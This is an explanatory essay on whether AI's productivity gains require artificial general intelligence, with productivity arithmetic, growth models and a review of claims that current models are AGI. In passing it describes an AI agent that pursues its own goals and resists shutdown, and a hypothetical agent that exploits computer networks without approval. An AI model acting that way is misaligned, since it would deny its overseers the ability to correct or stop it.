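# Whether AI's productivity gains require artificial general intelligence, and what the answer means for disaster scenarios

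## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, translate documents, drive taxis and predict the shapes of proteins. Forecasts of what they will add to the economy range from an amount barely detectable in economic statistics to growth without historical precedent. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable cognitive work, including work it was not built for. Some researchers fear that AGI would lead to a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large part of humanity or permanently ends people's control over their future.

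One response is to do without AGI. Its supporters think specialised systems can deliver most of AI's economic value. A specialised system does one task or a narrow family of tasks, and engineers would have to rebuild it to work in another field. Critics answer that very large gains need something close to AGI, or that companies will build AGI for profit whether or not the gains need it. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are another option. People can use them for many kinds of task without rebuilding them, and they may still fall well short of AGI.

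### The argument, and the ways it can fail

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defends the case for doing without AGI at length. He wants governments to prevent AGI, and he thinks that "Tool AI", his name for powerful systems that stay under human control, could transform medicine, speed up science and improve education in its place. Stripped down, the reasoning goes like this:

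1. People can have AI's economic gains without AGI.
2. The main catastrophic risk comes from AGI.
3. So people can keep the gains and avoid the main risk by not building AGI.

The conclusion needs both premises. Either could be false while the other is true, which gives four possible situations.

| | The main risk comes from AGI | Much of the risk comes from systems short of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **The gains do not need AGI** | The argument works. Forgoing AGI costs little and removes the main danger. | Forgoing AGI costs little, but much of the danger remains and needs other remedies. |
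| **The gains need AGI** | Safety has a high price. Companies and states have a strong incentive to build the dangerous thing. | Forgoing AGI gives up the gains and leaves much of the danger in place. |

Suppose somebody gives each premise a 70% chance of being true and treats the two as independent. The argument then has only a 49% chance of working (0.7 × 0.7), even though they think each premise is likely to be true. There is a 21% chance that the gains need AGI and AGI is the main danger, another 21% chance that the gains don't need AGI but much of the danger would remain without it, and a 9% chance that both premises fail.

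The worst case for policy is that the gains require AGI and AGI is also the main danger, because anyone who holds back leaves the reward to a rival. Aguirre says companies stand to capture a significant fraction of the world's annual output, which he puts at $100 trillion, by automating away the cost of labour. One per cent of that output is $1 trillion a year.

This incentive remains even if the gains don't need AGI. A company can profit from replacing wages with cheaper software even where a supervised tool would have given the economy the same benefit. Aguirre believes the benefits are available without AGI, yet he still describes companies and nations as racing towards it. So both premises could be true and AGI could still be built, unless something stops it.

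### Three properties inside one word

Much of the trouble comes from the term AGI, which combines properties that a system can have separately. Aguirre defines it as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Generality is how wide a range of tasks one system can do. Autonomy is how far a system plans and acts without a person approving each step. What he calls intelligence is easier to treat as capability, meaning how well the system does its tasks compared with people.

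Tools and agents also differ in autonomy. A tool returns a result for a person to use, while an agent pursues a goal through a series of its own actions. Real products fall at many points between the two.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Level of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor (such as AlphaFold) | Very low: one kind of scientific prediction | Very low: a scientist receives a structure and decides what to do with it | Far beyond what a person could work out unaided |
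| Chess engine | Very low: one game | Low: it picks moves, and has no effect off the board | Far above any human player |
| Self-driving car | Low: driving, often only in certain places | High: it makes a whole trip's decisions with nobody approving them | Good enough to carry passengers in some cities, not yet able to drive anywhere |
| Chatbot | High: law, cookery, algebra, poetry | Low: a person reads the answer and acts on it, or doesn't | Uneven: expert on some questions, careless on others |
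| Coding agent | Medium to high: software, and whatever people can do through software | High: it writes, runs and corrects code over many steps | Strong but uneven |

A self-driving car acts on its own at speed and could kill somebody, yet hardly anyone expects it to take over the world, because it can only drive. Autonomy alone therefore doesn't produce the danger that people associate with AGI. Superhuman ability alone doesn't either, since chess engines have had it for decades without posing that danger.

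The chatbot and the coding agent can run on the same model. They differ mostly in the software around it and the permissions that people grant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the general-purpose model that the company released in September 2026, describes an intermediate case. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the model can ask its user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes reasonable assumptions about routine matters and waits on consequential ones. This gives the model considerable autonomy while leaving the big decisions to a person. A company could increase or reduce that autonomy without training a new model.

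Definitions of AGI weight the three properties differently, so a system could in principle meet one definition and fail another. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements, breadth and autonomy. The definition at the start of this section covers breadth and capability but leaves out autonomy, so that one can ask separately whether a very capable general system would also have to act alone. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, puts the most weight on learning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which it published, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

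An easy mistake in this debate is to use AGI to mean a wide range of skills in premise 1 and an independent agent in premise 2. When asked whether the gains need AGI, people think of breadth. Software that reads X-rays doesn't need to draft contracts, so the gains seem not to need AGI. When asked whether AGI is dangerous, the same people think of an agent that pursues its own goals and resists shutdown. Both answers may be right, but no conclusion follows from combining them because they use different meanings of AGI. Giving up breadth could still leave independent agents, such as a program that only searches computer networks for weaknesses and exploits them without asking anyone. Broad skills could also be kept without independent agents, since a chatbot can answer questions on nearly everything while a person makes every decision.

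The repair is to pick one meaning and keep it. That produces two separate arguments:

- **On breadth:** specialised systems can supply the gains, and the main risk comes from systems with a wide range of skills.
- **On autonomy:** systems whose steps people approve can supply the gains, and the main risk comes from systems that act without approval.

Both arguments are valid, but they need different evidence. One depends on whether specialised systems can compete with general ones on cost and performance. The other depends on whether useful systems have to act on their own, which can be judged by how much human checks slow the work and how many errors they catch. Someone who believes only that specialised systems can supply the gains and that unsupervised agents are the main risk can't yet draw either conclusion, because they hold just one premise from each argument.

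### Whether any current system is AGI

General-purpose models are now ordinary commercial products. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman spoke of a billion ChatGPT users and described an industry-wide shift from chat to agents that carry out tasks. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra to individual subscribers, businesses and, through cloud providers, software developers. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, drawing on the International AI Safety Report 2026, notes that general-purpose models can solve advanced problems in mathematics and science but still make basic errors in projects with many steps.

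Whether any of them is AGI is disputed. At the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The company's launch materials made no such formal claim, according to Business Standard. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) observes that neither Huang nor Brockman offered a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

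The result that drew most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments in which the player gets no instructions and must work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that surrounds a model and controls what it can use and remember. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and 99.9% in one that also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness with reasoning effort set to none. Its predecessor scored 7.8% in the standard harness, so the advance was very large by either score.

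ARC Prize nonetheless declined to call Astra AGI. When it released the benchmark, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the environments have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, which most of the world lacks. That seems right, and OpenAI's own figures for office work support the caution. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete multi-step workflows, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks. One can't convert these scores into a share of the economy's work, because people who write benchmarks look for hard cases. But the scores fit poorly with the claim that Astra matches people at *most* valuable cognitive work.

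Newer events have not settled the matter. In November 2026 Elon Musk declared that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, had arrived, after news of a mathematical result that Anthropic's model Claude had helped to produce. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) described the result as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, but Outlook India reported that Claude had improved a related bound and that the hypothesis remained unsolved. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. This counts against claims that AI surpasses humans at everything, but less against claims of AGI defined by cognitive work, since driving is partly physical. Late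 that month, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, raised a problem closer to office work. It found OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra superb at extremely hard problems but bad at grasping what its user wanted.

Whether Astra counts as AGI affects the argument. If it does, AGI is already on sale, and forgoing it would mean withdrawing products that businesses use. If it doesn't, broad models that people supervise could support premise 1 much better than chess engines and protein predictors do.

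### Productivity, growth and three sizes of gain

Like "AGI", the phrase "AI's economic gains" is vague and needs defining. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is the yearly percentage change in that value, adjusted for inflation. Productivity is output per unit of input, most often per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital means things such as machines, buildings and software. TFP is the usual measure of how much technology adds to output.

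Nobody can observe TFP directly. Economists work it out as the growth left over once they have subtracted the contributions of capital and labour:

TFP growth = GDP growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of hours worked)

Suppose that in one year a country's GDP grows by 2.4%, its capital stock by 3% and its hours worked by 0.6%, and that a third of income goes to the owners of capital. Capital then accounts for 1.0 percentage point of growth and labour for 0.4, which leaves 1.0 for TFP. Output per hour rises by about 1.8%. A forecast that AI will "add one point" therefore means little unless the forecaster says whether it refers to GDP, output per hour or TFP. GDP growth can also rise without any improvement in TFP. If a rush to build data centres raised the growth of capital from 3% to 4.5%, for example, GDP would grow half a point faster.

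Gains from AI can be modest, large or explosive. A modest gain adds tenths of a percentage point to annual growth, a large gain adds several points, and an explosive gain makes growth keep accelerating. The paths in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. They start from Aguirre's round figure of $100 trillion for world output and assume 2% annual growth without AI. In the explosive case, the growth rate starts at 2% and doubles every two years.

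| Path | Growth per year | Output after 6 years | Output after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain from AI | 2% | $113 trillion | $122 trillion |
| Modest | 2.3% | $115 trillion | $126 trillion |
| Large | 6% | $142 trillion | $179 trillion |
| Explosive | 2%, doubling every two years | $131 trillion | $308 trillion |

Even the modest path yields about $3.6 trillion of extra output in the tenth year. The explosive path is behind the large one after six years but far ahead after ten. Two more years, with the growth rate doubled again, would take it to about $828 trillion. A few years of growth figures therefore can't show whether an economy is on the large path or the explosive one.

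Whether the gains require AGI depends on their size. A modest gain, meaning output about 3% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been, very probably does not require it. AI could produce that gain by making a limited share of tasks cheaper while people continue to do the rest.

Explosive growth comes closer to requiring AGI. Growth that keeps accelerating needs a workforce that expands along with output, and only machines can multiply that way. The economist Anton Korinek (2023) modelled two scenarios in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*. If AI automates a range of cognitive tasks and displaced workers move into new, more productive jobs, growth stays on its historical path. If AI advances to AGI, growth is much faster, because scarce labour no longer holds output back. However, Korinek assumes that AGI can perform *all* human work tasks, which is a stricter standard than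 performing most cognitive work. A system that met only the looser standard would leave some jobs to people, and those jobs might be enough to hold growth down.

Informed people disagree most about large gains, the several points a year in between. Whether such gains require AGI depends on bottleneck tasks, which machines cannot yet do and which limit total output however cheap everything else becomes. Partial automation, in which machines do some of the work and people do the rest, might deliver a large gain without AGI if these tasks are few and easy to work around, but it won't if they are many and hard to work around.

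A person can therefore consistently accept premise 1 for modest gains and reject it for explosive ones, and some of the disagreement over AGI is between people who have different sizes of gain in mind. The incentive to build AGI also grows with the size of the gains, so anyone who expects explosive growth should expect the pressure to build AGI to be strongest. In the table, the extra output in year ten is about $3.6 trillion for gains that supervised tools could probably deliver, and about $186 trillion for gains that seem to require AGI.

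## How much AI adds while people still do most of the work

Economists who try to work out what AI can add while people keep most of their jobs usually rely on one piece of arithmetic. Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, says how much a saving in one part of the economy raises productivity in the whole:

TFP gain ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving there

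Suppose $5 of every $100 an economy spends on production goes on bookkeeping, and new software cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 20%. The same books now cost $4, and the labour and capital this frees can make something else. Output rises by about 1% (0.05 × 0.20) with no extra inputs, which is a 1% gain in total factor productivity (TFP). The size of the gain depends on how much the economy was spending on the task and how much of that the software saves, not on how clever the software is or whether businesses could run without bookkeeping.

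The theorem assumes fairly competitive markets, so that prices reflect what things cost to make, and it is exact only for small changes. A large change alters the share used in the calculation. If bookkeeping became free, the saving would stop at $5, however good the software got. The theorem also counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work. It leaves out the value of a service that nobody could offer before, because there is no earlier cost for comparison.

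### Acemoglu's estimate, line by line

The best-known application of the theorem to AI is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. The paper, first circulated in 2024, uses four inputs to estimate how much AI would raise productivity over ten years.

1. **Share of tasks exposed to AI: about 20%.** This comes from a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, as MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* explains. They called a task exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes.
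2. **Share of those tasks that firms could profitably automate within the decade: 23%.** Many tasks are too small or too scattered to repay the cost of a system. Multiplying the first two inputs gives 4.6% of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23).
3. **Labour cost saved on each task: 27%.** He averaged two experiments with early chatbots and assistants, one on professional writing (about 40%) and one on customer support (about 14%).
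4. **Labour's share of the cost: about 53%.** The AI saves staff time but doesn't make the office or the equipment cheaper, so the total cost of an affected task falls by about 14.3% (0.27 × 0.53).

Multiplying 0.046 by 0.143 gives a TFP gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07% a year. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a table of published estimates, lists the annual figure as his. He then lowered his estimate because the experiments had covered easy tasks, where anyone can see whether the answer is good, and he expected smaller savings on hard ones. The lower gain is roughly 0.05% a year, according to MIT, and GDP ends the decade 1.1% to 1.6% higher. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms invest more when production gets cheaper.

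The second input looks like the weakest. The 23% comes from research on computer vision (software that interprets images), and firms have usually had to build such systems separately for each use. A general-purpose model is already built, and applying it to another task can cost very little. The third input is also open to challenge, since the tools in those experiments are now several generations old. Doubling the saving to 54% would bring it close to the 50% that the exposure study used as its threshold. The table shows how the estimate changes with these two inputs, with labour's share of cost held at 53%.

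| Case | Tasks exposed | Profitable share | Labour cost saved | TFP gain over ten years | TFP gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Double the saving | 20% | 23% | 54% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| Every exposed task profitable | 20% | 100% | 27% | 2.9% | 0.28% |
| Both changes | 20% | 100% | 54% | 5.7% | 0.56% |
| Exposed tasks need no labour at all | 20% | 100% | 100% | 10.6% | 1.0% |

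So someone can think Acemoglu is far too pessimistic about costs and savings and still arrive at about half a percentage point a year. Even the last row, where people spend no time on a fifth of the economy's tasks, gives only one point. A gain of three points a year for a decade would raise output by about 34%. To get that from automation alone, between half and two-thirds of all tasks would have to run without labour. The range is wide because the formula is only a rough guide for changes this large. Machines that could do that much of the economy's work would be close to AGI.

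Acemoglu draws the same conclusion. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, a June 2026 interview (Lichtenberg, 2026), he put the TFP gain over the next decade at roughly 0.55%, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated in the near term and GDP 1% or 1.5% higher. For truly huge gains from automation, he said, "we really, really need something close to AGI". That claim covers only automation, and he thinks there is another way to raise output.

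Acemoglu's 0.55% estimate is almost the same as his discounted 2024 estimate, although the models have improved enormously since then. Two months after the newer estimate, in Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, he praised the models' advances in coding, science and mathematics, but said they still needed "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that he saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding. This argument concerns how fast firms will adopt AI, so it supports a low profitable share for now more than for the whole decade.

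### Why others get more from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, estimate in two ways how much AI will add to annual productivity growth. The first method assumes that AI will raise productivity as much as earlier technological revolutions did, which gives 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, so the estimate depends on how well that comparison holds. The second uses Acemoglu's task-based formula with their own reading of the research on each input, and gives a central estimate of about 0.68 points. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* lists that figure as the low end of their range.

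A gain of 0.68 points a year comes to about 7% over a decade, more than ten times Acemoglu's 0.66%. No single input can account for that gap. Raising the exposed share from 20% to 100% would multiply his result by five, making every exposed task profitable would multiply it by a little over four, and removing the whole labour cost would multiply it by a little under four. Aghion and Bunel must therefore be more optimistic about at least two inputs. Because the inputs multiply, moderate disagreements about each of them can produce a very large disagreement about the total.

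OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief also begin with Acemoglu's method. Their paper *Miracle or Myth?* estimates that AI would add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points to annual TFP growth, according to the abstract reproduced in himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025).

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) bases its estimate of time savings on actual use instead of experiments. Researchers sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude appeared to save about 80% of that time. The researchers then weighted the savings by each task's share of a job and each job's share of national wages. Assuming that workers receive about 64% of all income, the result was total factor productivity growth of 1.1% a year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic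 Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*.

On the figures above, the saving per task explains only part of the gap between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates, though *AI Economics* (2026), an online comparison of the two, attributes all of it to that saving. Replacing Acemoglu's 27% saving with Anthropic's 80% raises his ten-year total from 0.66% to about 2%, while Anthropic's 1.1% a year compounds to almost 12%. Most of the remaining difference comes from the share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate. Acemoglu puts it below a quarter, whereas Anthropic's projection assumes broad adoption. With all exposed tasks included, an 80% saving and a labour share of 64%, Acemoglu's formula gives about 10% over the decade, close to Anthropic's figure.

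The 80% figure is doubtful. Claude was estimating the value of its own help, and people tend to bring it tasks they expect it to do well. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* reports that the model's time estimates were promisingly accurate on a set of software engineering tasks, but also acknowledges that the model lacks information about the user's expertise and working conditions. If someone copies an answer into a report and spends the next hour checking it, that hour doesn't appear in the conversation.

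Anthropic's estimate originally implied 1.8 percentage points a year of extra labour productivity growth. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company's researchers cut this figure by about half after counting how often Claude failed. On requests sent through its programming interface, Claude succeeded about 60% of the time with tasks of under an hour and about 45% of the time with tasks of more than five hours. It failed most often on the tasks that promised the largest savings. In ordinary chats, where a person can correct it along the way, success fell much more slowly as tasks got longer.

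If the TFP figure falls in the same proportion, Anthropic's estimate becomes about 0.55% a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.55% over a *decade*.

### Faster coding, and how much more software comes out

All these estimates weight the saving on a task and treat the result as a saving for the economy. People often generalize from a task without weighting it, so when they hear that AI makes some job 80% faster, they expect something like an 80% gain. If a worker spends a fifth of the week writing reports, an 80% saving on that task frees 16% of the week. If workers like this earn 5% of national wages, and wages make up 60% of costs, the economy saves about 0.5% (0.16 × 0.05 × 0.60). Even that figure assumes that the worker uses the free time for something equally valuable, and that colleagues can keep up with the extra reports.

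Programming is the best place to check that last assumption, because programmers adopted AI early and their software records each stage of the work. A developer saves a batch of changes as a "commit", then proposes adding changes to the shared program in a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews. Eventually the team packages the program as a release that people can install.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company put no limit on AI use,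 so the researchers regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Some of that rise could have happened without AI. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared that with the change among coworkers over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. They acknowledge that the exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, give average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

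The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But reviewing became a bottleneck. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

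Developers didn't have to undo merged changes more often, which is some reassurance about quality, though such counts can miss serious faults. The gain was about 44% in projects created since 2022. In older projects, which many established firms depend on, it was about 12%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Nobody measured what the added code was worth to the company or its customers.

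Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closer to measuring that. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through three generations of AI tools, and matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all three kinds of tool in use, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

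They explain the shrinkage by the human work that remains at each stage, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily one input can stand in for another. At zero, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 0.25 extra code helps a little, but can't make up for a shortage of people to check, combine and launch it. If code (C) and human effort (H) start at 1 and carry equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 means

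output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising C to 2.8, a 180% increase, while H stays at 1 gives an output of 1.24. Making C infinite raises output only to 1.26, so even better code-writing tools would add almost nothing unless they also reduced the human work at later stages. The equal weights are only for illustration, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including those of Apple and Google. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. Either the additional apps are poor or users need time to find them, and the data aren't enough to determine which. The data also leave out software that firms build for themselves or for business clients, which is the kind made by the company He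 and colleagues studied. Coding may therefore be contributing more than the app store data show.

If developers work the same hours, a 180% increase in commits means that the labour behind each commit has fallen by about 64%, and a 30% increase in releases means that the labour behind each release has fallen by about 23%. The first figure is fairly close to Anthropic's 80%, and the second is slightly below Acemoglu's 27%. Part of their disagreement over savings per task may therefore come from where the savings are measured, since they look much larger in commits than in releases. A release today may contain more than one did in 2024, so 23% could be too low. But AI has advanced furthest in coding, so it is hard to assume that savings on finished output would be larger in other kinds of work.

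None of this justifies Acemoglu's 23% estimate for the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate, and his total depends heavily on it. Productivity growth of half a percentage point a year from AI is easier to defend than his 0.07, but a full point would require both wide adoption and savings that aren't lost before the product is finished.

### New tasks for people

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects instead that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but sets aside the most important ways AI could raise output. The objection is a strong one because Acemoglu's own summary makes the result conditional on AI working through cost savings on tasks. Adding up those savings captures little of what AI might contribute through new products or faster science.

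Acemoglu has taken up part of this himself. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, distinguish five kinds of technological change:

- **Labour-augmenting** technology makes workers more productive at tasks they already do.
- **Capital-augmenting** technology improves the machines and software already in use.
- **Automating** technology gives a person's task to a machine.
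- **Expertise-levelling** technology lets people with less training do work that used to need an expert.
- **New task-creating** technology produces work that didn't exist before and needs new human skills.

They argue that only technology that creates new tasks is sure to make workers' skills more valuable. Other technologies may raise output but can make workers' knowledge less valuable. They imagine one tool that guides untrained people through aircraft repairs and another that advises trained mechanics on which tests to run. The first makes a mechanic's training less necessary, while the second requires that training and lets the mechanic take on harder problems.

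New tasks could add to what the economy makes without replacing anyone. In his June interview with Lichtenberg, Acemoglu gave the example of podcasts, which he said had massively expanded the demand for news. The AI involved may not have to be very reliable. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a tool that replaces a worker must be nearly flawless, whereas a stethoscope helps a doctor diagnose better even though it can't diagnose anything by itself. If they are right, an economy could get these gains with systems well short of AGI.

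The three economists call AI's potential as a collaborator "equally transformative" to its capacity to automate, but they don't estimate the gains in their abstract or introduction. By a rough calculation, if a tenth of all workers moved over ten years to new tasks worth 30% more than their old ones, output would rise by 3%, or 0.3% a year. That is more than four times Acemoglu's undiscounted estimate for automation. To reach three percentage points a year this way, the average worker's output would have to rise by a third in a decade, which seems very hard to do if each worker gets only a better adviser. Acemoglu's earlier paper also warned that some of the tasks AI creates could have negative social value, even where they add to GDP.

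The distinction between advising a worker and replacing one may also weaken as AI tools improve. An assistant that can recommend the right test for every faulty aircraft already has much of the knowledge an automated mechanic would need. Acemoglu and colleagues address this objection by arguing that AI will more often prove better at collaborating than at automating, because it is too untrustworthy to act alone. Their argument depends on AI remaining unreliable, and AI companies are working to make it more reliable.

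They don't expect market incentives alone to lead to collaboration, because leading firms see more profit in automating expertise than in extending it. At an event covered by MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act*, Acemoglu called the ambition to build AGI "the enemy of pro-worker AI" because it draws attention away from tools designed for a particular worker's needs.

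## Whether very large gains require machines that can do all the work

The estimates so far put AI's contribution at about a percentage point a year at most, and Acemoglu's is less than 1% over a decade. Gains of several points a year would require machines to take over far more of the work. How much more depends on what happens to displaced workers and on how essential the tasks that machines still can't do are to the economy.

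### Moving workers to the tasks that remain

Suppose a hospital's staff spend half their hours on records and half on patients, and each patient needs a fixed amount of both. Software takes over the records at no cost. If the record-keepers retrain as nurses, the hospital has twice as many hours for patients and can treat twice as many. If they leave instead, it treats as many patients as before with half the staff.

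The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. Suppose it needs its tasks in fixed proportions, machines free a share s of all working hours, and the workers move to the tasks that remain. Those tasks used to get a share 1 − s of the hours and now get all of them, so

new output = old output × 1 / (1 − s)

| Share of hours freed | Output afterwards | Growth per year if spread over 20 years | Extra growth per year after that |
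|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% | 0 |
| 80% | 5 times | 8.4% | 0 |
| 95% | 20 times | 16.2% | 0 |

These gains are much larger than those from the cost-saving formula, partly because the example assumes that investment keeps up with growth. A hospital with twice as many patients, for instance, needs more beds and wards as well as more nurses. Even so, machines that free only half of all working hours could add 3.5 points a year for two decades, a large gain by the earlier standard. People would still do all the tasks in the other half.

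The zeros in the last column are just as important. Output rises while automation spreads because workers keep moving into the remaining tasks. Once machines have taken over every task they can do, workers stop moving, and growth falls back to the rate that other sources provide.

The most common mistake here is to confuse a one-off rise in the level of output with a lasting rise in its growth rate. Suppose an economy that normally grows by 2% a year frees 80% of its working hours over 20 years, so that it grows by about 10.5% a year during that time. Someone who extrapolated that rate would expect output to rise more than sevenfold over the next 20 years, but it would rise by only about half. It is also a mistake to dismiss a gain because it happens only once. If one economy gets a fivefold gain and then grows by 2% a year, another that starts from the old level and grows by 4% a year needs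 about 83 years to catch up.

Even accelerating growth can be temporary. If machines free 95% of hours in 20 equal yearly steps, output rises by 5% in the first year and by 95% in the last, because the final step removes almost half of the work that people still do. The extra growth falls to zero the following year because the steps have ended.

Fixed proportions are the harshest assumption, since nobody can make do with less of a scarce service by using more of a cheap one. The elasticity of substitution, introduced earlier for code and human effort, measures how far they can. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out what happens when machines provide a practically unlimited amount of the automated tasks and all other resources move to the rest. Written in terms of the elasticity σ, their result is

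new output = old output × (1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 72 times | 400 times |

Total output always has a ceiling when σ is below 1. If σ reached 1, unlimited output of any one task would make total output unlimited. The ceilings in the bottom row are probably out of reach, because "practically unlimited" is a strong assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI only ever added nine times the existing input to each automated task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

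Nobody knows what σ would be in an economy full of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States, but those measure how easily capital replaces labour, which isn't quite the same as how easily one task replaces another.

### Why the last tasks matter so much

Televisions and food have become much cheaper, but they are poor substitutes for health care and education. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* explains that such services have proved hard to make more efficient, so they have become relatively expensive and take up a growing share of people's income. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. As an economy gets better at making some things, its growth depends more on the things that remain hard to make efficiently.

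Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, machines do the automated tasks, people do the rest, and σ is below 1. Automation raises output by concentrating a given number of workers on fewer tasks, as it did in the hospital.

In the model, an economy can come very close to full automation without growing any faster than it does today. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, then with fixed proportions and plenty of machines, output per worker grows by about 2% a year. After a century people do only 13% of the original tasks, and growth is still 2%. Aghion and colleagues simulate a similar path on which automation approaches 100% without ever reaching it. Growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two-thirds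 of all income, because automated goods keep getting cheaper while the few human tasks stay essential.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure these effects. They call essential tasks "weak links", because output can't exceed what the scarcest one allows. They had ChatGPT's research tool list the tasks that each part of the American economy has always needed, then judge how automated each one was at various dates. For all private business, the automated share was 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. By the fixed-proportions formula, that change alone would multiply output per worker by about 3.5, which works out to growth of 1.7% a year, roughly the ordinary rate. The machines involved, from combine harvesters to welding robots, were nearly all specialised.

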